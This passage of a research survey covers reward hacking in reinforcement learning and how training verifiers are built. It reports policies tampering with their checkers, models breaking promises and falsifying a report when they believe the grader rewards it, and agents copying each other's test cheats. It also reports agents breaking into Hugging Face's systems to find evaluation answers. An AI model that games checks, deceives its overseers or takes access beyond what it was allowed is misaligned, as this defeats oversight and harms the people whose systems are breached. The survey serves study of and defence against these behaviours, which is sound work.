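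Chance may explain why only some of the cases went wrong, because training can reinforce a hack only after the policy has tried it. Suppose one attempt in 100,000 alters the checker. At R1-Zero's 512 attempts per step, a 200-step run would have about a 64% chance of including at least one such attempt, so a run without any tampering could just have been lucky.

In Wu's study, the policy's early attempts to overwrite its evaluator failed and became rarer, but later attempts succeeded. One small model, Phi-4-mini, ended up hacking in 99.9% of its attempts and solving only 1.2% of the tasks. Anyone who stopped monitoring while the attempts were becoming rarer would have wrongly concluded that the problem was going away.

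Keeping the checker on a separate system that the policy cannot write to should prevent this kind of hack. It would not help with a checker that accepts bad work even without tampering.

### Testing whether a model follows its grader

Researchers can test for reward-seeking by changing what a model believes about its grader and seeing whether the model behaves differently. Stating in the prompt what the grader rewards is unreliable, because a capable model may recognise the statement as a test. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, instead uses further training to teach the model the belief.

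They begin with a description of a fictional world in which, for example, the grader rewards one style of code and users prefer the opposite. A language model expands this into about 4,600 documents for each party, including news articles, memos and academic papers. The documents describe what each party wants but never how AI models behave, so the model cannot simply copy a described behaviour. A second copy of the model trains on documents with the two preferences swapped. Both copies then do the same tasks, and the measure of reward-seeking is

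(rate of style A when the grader wants A and users want B) − (rate of style A when users want A and the grader wants B)

A model that always follows the grader's preference scores 1, and one that ignores both parties scores 0. The second party is needed because a model told only that the grader likes style A might infer that users like it too, and use it for that reason. Højmark and colleagues saw this happen in their early experiments.

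They applied the method to checkpoints, which are copies of OpenAI's o3 saved during its reinforcement learning. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool that it needed to finish the task. Some documents said that the grader rewarded finishing the task and that OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, while others said the reverse. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

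| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The 87% is close to the late checkpoint's rate before it read any documents, so the documents did not teach it to break promises. The large change came from believing that the grader rewards honesty. A simple drive to finish tasks cannot explain this, because it would not depend on what the grader rewards. The gap was also much larger for the late checkpoint than for the early one in a second test, where the model could avoid bad consequences by falsifying a regulatory report.

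Højmark and colleagues compared four checkpoints on 14 sets of tasks involving harmless choices of coding style. On average, the models sided with the grader more as training went on, while their preferences among the other parties changed little. The increase was clear on short Python problems, but the results were mixed on longer agentic ones.

The method also gave sensible results on two models that had learned to hack unit tests during training by Redwood Research. The average gap in favour of the grader was 86 points for the hacking version of gpt-oss-120b and 33 for the original. For Kimi K2.5, the corresponding gaps were 15 and 2 points.

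The o3 checkpoints had no safety training, so these figures do not describe the model that OpenAI released. They also come from a single training run.

### Why the result did not replicate on Olmo 3

*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 4 December 2026) reports trying the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after RLVR, and not finding the effect.

Olmo 3's training may not have produced reward-seeking. OpenAI's run was probably much larger, which may matter because a model has to recognise that it has a grader before it can try to satisfy it. The kind of task may matter too. If an honest solution is usually the easiest way to pass a check, there is little to gain from reasoning about the grader.

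Alternatively, the method may have failed to detect reward-seeking. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training settings extensively, and they warn that a null result on a new model could mean either no reward-seeking or a poor set-up. Even when a model could recall the documents when asked directly, it did not always use them in a task. Documents about OpenAI's leadership may also mean little to a model from another developer, which could explain the small gaps for Kimi K2.5.

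This method found a strong trend in one OpenAI training run and larger gaps in two models that had learned to hack. That evidence is narrower than Meinke's claim that models are now "pretty convergently" reward-seeking, and the Olmo result is a reason not to assume that every RLVR run has the same effect. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common, which could help explain differences between runs.

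### Whether learned cheating spreads

A model that learns one way to cheat may become more likely to try others. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a set of coding problems with 26 kinds of exploitable verifier. After fine-tuning on some of these kinds, GPT-OSS models hacked the kinds left out of training significantly more often, whether or not anyone asked them to.

Cheating can also lead to misbehaviour unrelated to passing tests. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that models that had learned to hack in its production training environments then behaved badly in unrelated evaluations, an effect called *emergent misalignment*. UK AISI's *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reproduced some of this outside Anthropic. One of the most misaligned models was a 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo. The worst individual examples came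 from models that had learned about the hacks through prompts, but some models that had learned about them from synthetic documents misbehaved more often overall.

The two Olmo results are compatible because UK AISI's model had learned to cheat, while ordinary RLVR on Olmo 3 may have rewarded little cheating. Running the belief test on an Olmo model known to cheat would show whether the test can detect reward-seeking in Olmo models.

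Anthropic returned to the subject in August 2026 and, according to InternetUA, again found that models that learned to cheat in training went on to more serious misbehaviour. A month earlier, OpenAI agents had left their test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to look for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation. Meinke argues that training had surely never rewarded such a break-in, so pursuing a high score must have led the agents to it. The incident fits that explanation, but there was no comparison group of agents with a different belief about their grader, as there was in the experiments with documents.

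Agents can also pick up cheating from one another without any training. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. When the agents were told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before any teammate had submitted anything. Among those that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. Among those that saw an AI reviewer reject the cheat, 34% still cheated.

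The habit carried over to a new problem with an empty record, where 70% of agents cheated again if they had earlier seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32% if they had earlier seen an empty record. This suggests that a training system in which agents share their work should remove rejected cheats from the shared record as well as deny them a reward.

### Remedies and the evidence for them

Explicit instructions are the easiest remedy to apply. In the experiment by Roth and colleagues, precise instructions almost eliminated access to the planted files for four of the five agents. A general warning only halved the rate of access. But developers can write a precise instruction only if they know about the weakness, and GLM-5.2 looked for a loophole in the wording of the most specific ban.

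An instruction that the verifier does not enforce could backfire during training, because the model is rewarded for disobeying whenever it ignores the instruction and still passes. In *inoculation prompting*, developers instead tell the model during training that the shortcut is acceptable, so that taking it does not go against their wishes. Højmark and colleagues say this partly limits the spread from shortcuts to other misbehaviour but can still have undesirable effects.

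Repairing the tasks removes the opportunity to cheat, but developers have to find the weaknesses first. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) reports an audit in which three leading models tried to pass 1,860 terminal tasks without solving them. They could not see the verifiers' code, yet they found a way to cheat on 409 tasks, or 22%. A language model decided which passing runs were cheats, and a manual check of 49 of the affected tasks found no mistakes. Developers can use audits like this to decide which tasks to repair or drop before training, although the count covers only the weaknesses these three models found.

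Held-out checks can reveal cheating in an agent's results. *BAITBENCH* gives agents data-analysis tasks with a shortcut that works on the public data but not on a hidden portion. If an agent scored 92% on the public data and 70% on the hidden data, the 22-point gap would suggest that it had used the shortcut. The MBPP experiment described earlier compared weaker and stronger tests in a similar way. This method works only if the hidden test does not share the public test's weakness, because a shortcut that works on both produces no gap.

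Developers can also reward an agent for admitting that it failed. DeepSeek's reward for proofs and Microsoft's process score both do this, but neither company's experiments measured whether this reward reduces cheating.

A calculation suggests that such a reward depends on the verifier catching the cheats. Suppose an agent makes a group of eight attempts at a task and never solves it. It cheats in one attempt, honestly reports failure in three and falsely claims success in four. An honest report earns 0.3 and a false claim earns 0. The table shows the GRPO advantages.

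| Attempt | Verifier accepts the cheat | Verifier rejects the cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Cheat | +2.38 | −0.77 |
| Honest report of failure | +0.20 | +1.29 |
| False claim of success | −0.74 | −0.77 |

If the verifier accepts the cheat, training still favours cheating far more than honesty. The reward for reporting failure also creates an incentive to give up. An agent with less than a 30% chance of solving a task honestly would earn more on average by reporting failure immediately. A smaller reward would weaken that incentive, but it would also make honesty less attractive than a false claim that might pass.

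In the o3 experiment, the late checkpoint broke its promise in only 9% of cases when it believed that its grader rewarded honesty, so a reward for honesty might well change behaviour. But if the model is honest only because it expects a reward, it may stop being honest when it believes that no one is grading.

### Why a falling cheating rate does not prove the verifier sound

*A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers the Gray Swan results, and its summary line includes the question of whether they mark the end of reward hacking. The low rates of reward hacking are good news for users of those models, but they measure the models' behaviour, and the verifiers used in training may be as weak as before.

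If 22% of tasks can be hacked, as in the audit of terminal tasks, an agent that cheats on half of those tasks cheats on 11% of all tasks. If a later version cheats on only 4% of the hackable tasks, its overall rate falls to 0.9%, even though 22% of tasks can still be hacked. Further training on those tasks could raise the rate again, because training makes an accepted cheat more likely when it scores higher than the other attempts in its group.

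The rate also depends on which cheats the test can detect. Højmark and colleagues note that the evaluation group METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. Yet on Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench, GPT-5.6 Sol cheated less often than Gemini 3.1 Pro in all five conditions and less often than GLM-5.2 in four of them. A model can therefore improve on one test while still cheating in ways the test does not cover, and a reward-seeking model might stop cheating only where it expects to be caught.

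Even a policy that never tries to cheat can earn rewards for bad work. Many of the wrong programs that passed MBPP's tests contained ordinary bugs. A cheating rate would not count these programs, or correct work that the verifier rejects. To check whether a verifier is sound, developers have to measure how often it accepts wrong work and how often it rejects correct work. They need to do this on labelled attempts, including some by strong models that are trying to fool the verifier, and repeat the measurement as the policy improves.

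## Whether one verifier can serve every domain

A developer who has measured and repaired a verifier for web shopping has to start again for legal research or hospital records. A single verifier that worked in every domain would avoid this repetition and allow reinforcement learning on tasks that nobody can check automatically today. Whether one is possible depends on what any verifier needs to reach a correct verdict.

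### Criterion, evidence and competence

A verifier needs a *criterion* for success, *evidence* of what the agent did and what resulted, and the *competence* to tell whether the evidence meets the criterion. Tasks differ in which of these are missing.

| Task | Criterion | Evidence | Competence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prove a theorem | Clear: every step must follow | Complete: it is all on the page | Scarce: few people can judge an advanced proof |
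| Buy a particular face wash online | Mostly clear | Partly hidden: the shop holds the order records | Common |
| Write a business plan for a bakery | Disputed: profit, growth or survival, and over what period | Mostly in the future | Doubtful: experienced investors often back failures |

A stronger judge mainly adds competence, so it helps most with the proof. Lean can check the proof instead, but only against the formal statement, which may be weaker than the intended problem. For the purchase, a simple program that can read the shop's order records has more information than a strong judge that sees only screenshots.

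The business plan is the hardest case. A rubric can confirm that the plan contains a cash-flow forecast, but not that the business will attract customers. The user can give an opinion of the plan immediately, but that opinion measures how much they like it. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning*, Patel and AJ (2025) attribute GPT-4o's sycophancy (flattering and agreeing with users) partly to OpenAI's training on user preferences.

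### Whether checking is easier than doing

People who hope for a general verifier often assume that checking work takes less skill than doing it. AI researcher Jason Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives the example of a Sudoku puzzle, which can take a long time to solve but only a moment to check. Wei's "verifier's law" holds that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it, and that AI will solve every solvable task that is easy to verify.

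Wei lists five conditions that make a task easy to train on: people agree on what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the verdict closely tracks quality, and a checker can rank solutions instead of only passing or failing them. As evidence, Wei notes that nearly all popular AI benchmarks of the past ten years meet the first four conditions and that AI has solved most benchmarks so far. But Wei adds that a benchmark that failed these conditions would struggle to become popular. Researchers therefore have little record of progress on hard-to-check tasks, so they mostly lack the comparison that would test the law.

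Wei also gives exceptions. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as long as adding them, and checking every fact in an essay can take longer than writing it. Monperrus describes the same imbalance in scientific publishing, where reviewers take hours to check a paper that AI can generate in minutes.

With an answer key or a good set of tests, a program can check thousands of attempts with almost no extra effort. But someone has to prepare these first, which is much more worthwhile for a competition problem that a model will attempt many times than for a plan that one bakery needs once.

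A check can also be easy because it is shallow. Wei writes that any layperson can quickly tell whether a website like Instagram works, but this holds only for the features the person tries. A quick check can miss a fault that exposes private messages under rare conditions, and ruling out all faults means covering every case. Training makes this worse because the policy keeps producing attempts and the verifier rewards the faulty ones it misses.

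Without an answer key, checking a solution can be nearly as hard as producing one. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) had 15 models solve problems in mathematics, general knowledge and logical reasoning, then judge one another's solutions without seeing the answers. On problems of medium difficulty, the models that solved more problems also judged solutions better, with a correlation above 0.9. On hard mathematics problems, which the models solved only 10% to 30% of the time, even the best judges levelled off at a balanced accuracy of about 65%. Balanced accuracy averages the share of correct solutions accepted and the share of wrong ones rejected, so guessing would score 50%.

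The judges' written reasoning helps explain why. They often solved the problem themselves and compared the answers. When they wrongly rejected a correct solution to a hard problem, their own answer contained a mistake 39.1% of the time.

### Results that take months to appear

Some tasks have a clear criterion and a reliable measurement, but the measurement comes too late. Wei's example is a diet of only bison and broccoli, which takes a moment to propose and years to test. A bakery's first-year profit has the same problem.

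Reinforcement learning multiplies the delay, because each update requires the results of attempts by the current policy. If every result took six months, 100 updates would take 50 years, and R1-Zero's 10,400 updates would take 5,200 years. Running more attempts in parallel makes each update more precise but does not shorten the wait.

The results would also be noisy. A sound plan can fail because roadworks close the street, and a poor one can succeed because a competitor shuts down. If 40% of good plans and 20% of bad ones made a profit, profit would have a J of only 0.2 as a verifier.

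Developers can replace a result that arrives late with something faster, such as orders in the first month, a simulated market or an expert's forecast. Each substitute is a different criterion from the result itself, and a policy may find ways to satisfy it without improving the result. For example, heavy discounts would raise first-month orders but could ruin the business. Past cases are of limited help because outcomes exist only for plans that someone carried out, so there is no result to look up for a new plan the policy writes.

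### One strong general judge

One approach is to build the best possible judge and give it more computing power. In 2025, The Decoder's *OpenAI prepares to launch GPT-5, but big leaps are unlikely*, drawing on reporting by The Information, described a "universal verifier" at OpenAI that automatically rated responses, even in subjective tasks such as creative writing. OpenAI reportedly also used it for the model that reached gold-medal level at the 2025 Mathematical Olympiad. These are press reports, and The Decoder's summary doesn't give error rates or explain how the verifier works. The Olympiad result is weak evidence that the verifier is universal, because mathematicians agree on what makes a proof correct and can check it from the text alone.

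*General-Reasoner* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2025) collected questions from educational websites and used Gemini models to select those with short, checkable answers. It dropped the questions that Gemini 2.0 Flash got right in all eight attempts or in none, which left about 230,000 in subjects including physics, chemistry, finance and the humanities. It also trained General-Verifier, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, to decide whether a short answer matches the reference. In one physics question, the reference was 4.9 J and the answer was 4.9 N·m, which is the same amount of work. A rule-based checker rejected the answer, but General-Verifier accepted it.

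On 50,000 answers that Gemini had judged correct, General-Verifier agreed with Gemini 78.7% of the time, while the rules agreed 22.2% of the time. The sample contained no answers that Gemini had judged wrong, so this test could not measure false positives. In other tests, General-Verifier accepted up to 87% of empty responses. Its advantage over the rules was much smaller when it was used as a reward. After 120 training steps, Qwen3-4B scored 60.1% on MMLU-Pro, a test covering 14 subject areas, with rewards from General-Verifier and 58.1% with rewards from the rules. On mathematics the difference was 0.4 points.

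In a longer training run with General-Verifier, Qwen2.5-7B's score on MMLU-Pro rose from 47.7% to 58.9%. It improved in every subject area, with gains ranging from 6.6 points in law to 17.0 in chemistry. General-Verifier therefore covers many subjects, but it handles only questions with a short reference answer.

*LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026), released in July 2026, describes a method that needs no reference answer and can judge whole agent runs. A language model reads two attempts, and the method scores each one by averaging all the possible scores, weighted by the probability the model gives to each. Suppose the model gives one attempt a 5 with probability 0.6 and a 4 with probability 0.4, and gives another a 5 with probability 0.9 and a 4 with probability 0.1. An ordinary judge, which takes the most likely score, gives both attempts a 5, while the averages are 4.6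 and 4.9. The full method uses a 20-point scale, eight readings and three criteria.

Kwok and colleagues illustrate this with two attempts to speed up a database query. Over 100 readings, an ordinary judge preferred the correct attempt 12 times and tied 88 times. The averaged 20-point scores never tied, and the correct attempt scored higher 77 times and the wrong one 23 times. Breaking the ordinary judge's ties by coin toss would have given about 56 correct choices, so averaging recovered information that the ties had hidden. But it also turned some ties into wrong verdicts.

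The table shows success rates when the method chose one of several attempts at each task.

| Benchmark | Attempts to choose from | Average attempt | Chosen attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, command-line work | Five by GPT-5.5 | 83.1% | 86.5% |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repair | One each by three models | 76.1% | 78.2% |
| MedAgentBench, patient records | Five by Claude Opus 4.8 | 70.2% | 73.3% |

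A perfect verifier would have reached 92.1% on Terminal-Bench and 84.4% on SWE-bench Verified, so the method captured about 38% of the possible improvement on the first and 25% on the second. On SWE-bench Verified, it beat the best of the three models by only 1.4 points. The robotics result is stronger. Given two videos of a robot following the same instruction, the method picked the one with more progress 87.4% of the time. The same model was right 70.8% of the time when it gave ordinary scores, and the best reward model trained specifically for robotics was right 81.4% of the time.

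The gains in reinforcement learning were modest. On mathematics problems, adding the method's scores to the usual reward let Qwen3-8B reach the same accuracy with about 10% fewer training steps. On one simulated robot task, training needed 1.8 times fewer steps, and the final success rate was 76% instead of 69%. In both experiments, the reward still included the task's own success check, so the method worked as a supplement to a verifier and was not tested as a replacement.

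### When the policy outgrows the judge

A general judge also has to improve as the models it judges improve. The drop described earlier comes from the study by Zhou and colleagues, in which Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions to mathematics problems by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by the stronger Qwen3-32B. The share rejected is the judge's *true negative rate*, or 1 minus its false positive rate. All the models had made mistakes on the problems in this comparison, so the drop does not simply come from giving the stronger model harder problems.

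Weak models often contradicted themselves, which a judge can notice without solving the problem, while strong models tended to make a mistake early, such as overlooking a case, and then reason consistently from it.

J is the true negative rate minus the false negative rate, so it can never exceed the true negative rate. Even if Qwen2.5-72B accepted every correct solution, its J would fall from 0.68 to 0.17. Zhou and colleagues compared different models rather than following one through training, so they did not show that a judge deteriorates this quickly during a run.

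Replacing the judge with a stronger one helped less than expected. Accuracy rose by at most about 10 points whether GPT-4o or the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B filtered the solutions of strong models. The models in this study date from 2024 and 2025, and current judges would surely catch more of these mistakes. But current policies are also stronger, so developers would have to keep improving the judge in every domain where they use it.

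A judge may also be good enough in one domain and harmful in another. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which judges with an accuracy of 92% or more improved a policy, while those at 81% or below left it worse than before training. These thresholds are rough and come from one study, but if they hold more widely, a judge that averages 90% across domains could still make the policy worse in some of them.

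### Nine judges, about two votes

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested whether several judges could cover one another's weaknesses, using nine models from seven developers as judges. The models' main task was to decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The majority view of 100 human annotators served as the correct answer.

If k judges have errors with an average correlation of φ, the panel is worth about

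k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent votes. Here φ was 0.391, so nine judges were worth 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18 votes. With this correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 1/0.391, or about 2.6. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced less than one such case. When the judges were unanimous, they were still wrong 9.1% of the time.

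The panel was right on 72.0% of items and its best member on 71.8%. On two other sets of questions, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. A panel can still help when a developer doesn't know in advance which judge is best, because this one beat its average member by 4.5 points on the main task. Better ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to correlation.

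Human annotators disagreed moderately or strongly on two-thirds of the items, so some of the shared "errors" may be reasonable readings that most annotators did not choose. Kohli found about the same number of effective votes on pairs of chatbot responses but did not test agent runs. For agents, giving judges different evidence may matter more than using different models. Nine judges reading the same screenshots would all miss that an order never went through, while one program that queries the shop's records would catch it.

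### A shared procedure with local checks

Another approach is to use the same procedure across domains but change the checks. LLM-as-a-Verifier does this to some extent by leaving space in its prompt for domain-specific criteria. For code, the criteria are whether the attempt meets every requirement, whether the output has the expected form, and whether the logs contain signs of failure. The plug-and-play verifier goes further. It has separate checks for search, code, images and mathematics, and the same training code uses all of them.

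Some rules should carry over to almost any agent task, such as writing the rubric before seeing the run and trusting stored records over the agent's account, as VeriCUA does, but each kind of software needs its own way to obtain those records. Of the positions in this debate, the evidence on agents best supports sharing the rules that domains have in common and leaving the criterion and the evidence for each task to local checks. But researchers have mostly tested these systems on one kind of task at a time or built new checks for each kind, so it is unclear how much work the shared rules save.

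Microsoft's Universal Verifier, which covers only computer use, took one expert three weeks and 32 experiments to develop, and has about 3,000 lines of code and 2,000 lines of prompts. Rosset and colleagues also tested whether an AI agent could develop the verifier. They deleted the prompts, kept the code, and gave Claude Opus 4.6 the design principles and the labelled runs. They told it to raise agreement with people without raising the false positive rate. A second agent checked that the first did not copy test examples into the prompts.

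After about a day, or 5% of the expert's time, the agent's verifier levelled off at a kappa of around 0.55, compared with about 0.7 for the expert's. Rosset and colleagues describe this as roughly 70% of the expert's quality, although 0.55 is closer to 80% of 0.7. The agent made small, cautious edits and missed the structural changes that had produced the expert's largest gains. When the agent started from the expert's best verifier, it improved on that version.

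That last result may be partly overfitting, because the agent tuned the verifier on the same 140 runs used to measure its quality. Newer models might also find more of the structural ideas. But the agent got its criterion from runs that people had labelled, so a new domain would need its own labelled runs.

### Building an environment for each kind of work

Companies that train agents also buy or build many separate *environments*, which are simulated workplaces with tasks and checks. More than 35 companies have emerged to supply them, according to SemiAnalysis, an industry research firm. Some hire developers to copy the interfaces of sites such as DoorDash or Uber Eats. A copy often costs about $20,000, and OpenAI has bought hundreds of them for ChatGPT Agent.

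A copy of a shopping site can solve the evidence problem, because whoever runs it can read its database after every attempt. The copy also lets an agent place thousands of orders without buying anything. But it leaves out much of what makes the real site difficult, such as the CAPTCHAs and bot-blocking software that Patel and AJ note appear at unpredictable moments. An environment must also respond quickly, survive crashes and stop the agent from escaping or exploiting it.

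Start-ups such as Mechanize and Prime Intellect supply environments, and the data-labelling companies Mercor and Surge are investing in them too, according to TechCrunch's *Silicon Valley bets big on 'environments' to train AI agents*. People with doctorates in science and engineering write difficult questions and the rubrics that judges use. OpenAI had more than 260 physicians write the rubrics for HealthBench.

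Estimates of spending vary. Barber and Denain, writing for the research group Epoch AI, cite a September 2025 report by The Information that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. In *RL Environments for Agentic AI*, the investment firm Wing estimated that Anthropic was spending tens of millions of dollars a year with suppliers of coding and computer-use environments. Wing expected Anthropic's total to grow three- to fivefold into 2026, but even $100 million growing fivefold would be only half of $1 billion. The two figures don't necessarily conflict, because the larger one was only under discussion and may also cover other kinds of environment.

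Different environments can use different types of verifier. Patel and AJ report that Alibaba trained Qwen3 in more than 20 domains with three kinds of reward: rules, judges with reference answers and judges without them. They expect AI companies to extend such training to hundreds of specialised domains. This approach can cover much office work, but no training environment can reproduce the market in which a new bakery will compete.

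### Rewarding the probability of a reference answer

Training may not need a separate verifier if a good reference answer already exists. *Reinforcing General Reasoning Without Verifiers* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces VeriFree, in which the policy writes its reasoning and the reward is the probability it then gives to the reference answer. If that answer is 42, and the policy gives "42" a probability of 0.6 after one line of reasoning and 0.2 after another, the rewards are 0.6 and 0.2.

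When only one wording is correct, VeriFree has the same average effect as RLVR with exact matching. After the better line of reasoning, the policy would write 42 in 60% of attempts, so exact matching would give an average reward of 0.6. VeriFree uses that average directly, which removes the randomness of sampling an answer. It also doesn't need a second model in memory. It matched or beat training with a verifier model in mathematics and on MMLU-Pro, GPQA and SuperGPQA, which covers 285 graduate-level disciplines.

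The method works less well when a correct answer can take many forms. Gupta and Joshi point out that it gives too little credit to correct paraphrases, and that adding equivalent answers to the reference helped only slightly. The score also tends to fall as answers get longer. If the policy gives each token of a 20-token answer a probability of 0.9, the whole answer has a probability of only 0.12. A related method, RLPR, uses the average probability per token, which stays at 0.9 in this example. On general questions, RLPR's score ranked a correct answer above a wrong one about 90% of the time, compared with 69% for a verifier model and 61% for rules.

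VeriFree still needs a reference answer as its criterion. It can't score a completed purchase by the probability of a reference answer, because a purchase is a change in a shop's records, not a text with a probability. A business plan is a text, but rewarding the probability of one reference plan would penalise equally good plans that took a different approach.

### Relying on transfer

The last possibility is to train in domains where checking is easy and hope the skill carries over to the others. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, quoted by The Decoder, wrote that progress on unverifiable tasks has to come from the "neural net magic of generalization" or from weaker methods such as imitation.

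General-Reasoner provides some evidence, because Ma and colleagues also trained models on only the mathematics questions in their collection. The last column of the table shows how much of the full improvement these models achieved.

| Model and test | Before | Mathematics only | All subjects | Share of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, MMLU-Pro | 47.7% | 56.9% | 58.9% | 82% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, SuperGPQA | 26.7% | 29.8% | 34.2% | 41% |
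| Qwen2.5-14B, MMLU-Pro | 53.3% | 64.8% | 66.6% | 86% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, SuperGPQA | 30.7% | 35.6% | 39.5% | 56% |

Training on mathematics alone accounted for most of the gain on MMLU-Pro and about half of it on SuperGPQA. Transfer of reasoning may not explain all of this, because MMLU-Pro includes mathematics and physics, and these base models could have gained points just by learning to finish with an answer in the expected form. The standard instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B scores 57.0% on MMLU-Pro, practically the same as the model trained on mathematics.

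Training in one domain can also hurt performance in another. Ma and colleagues note that s1, another model trained to reason, improved greatly in mathematics but lost 4% to 6% on MMLU-Pro.

All the tests in the table have answer keys. To check whether the skill had carried over to business plans, a developer would need some way to tell good plans from bad ones. So transfer can remove the need for a verifier during training, but developers still need one to check the result.
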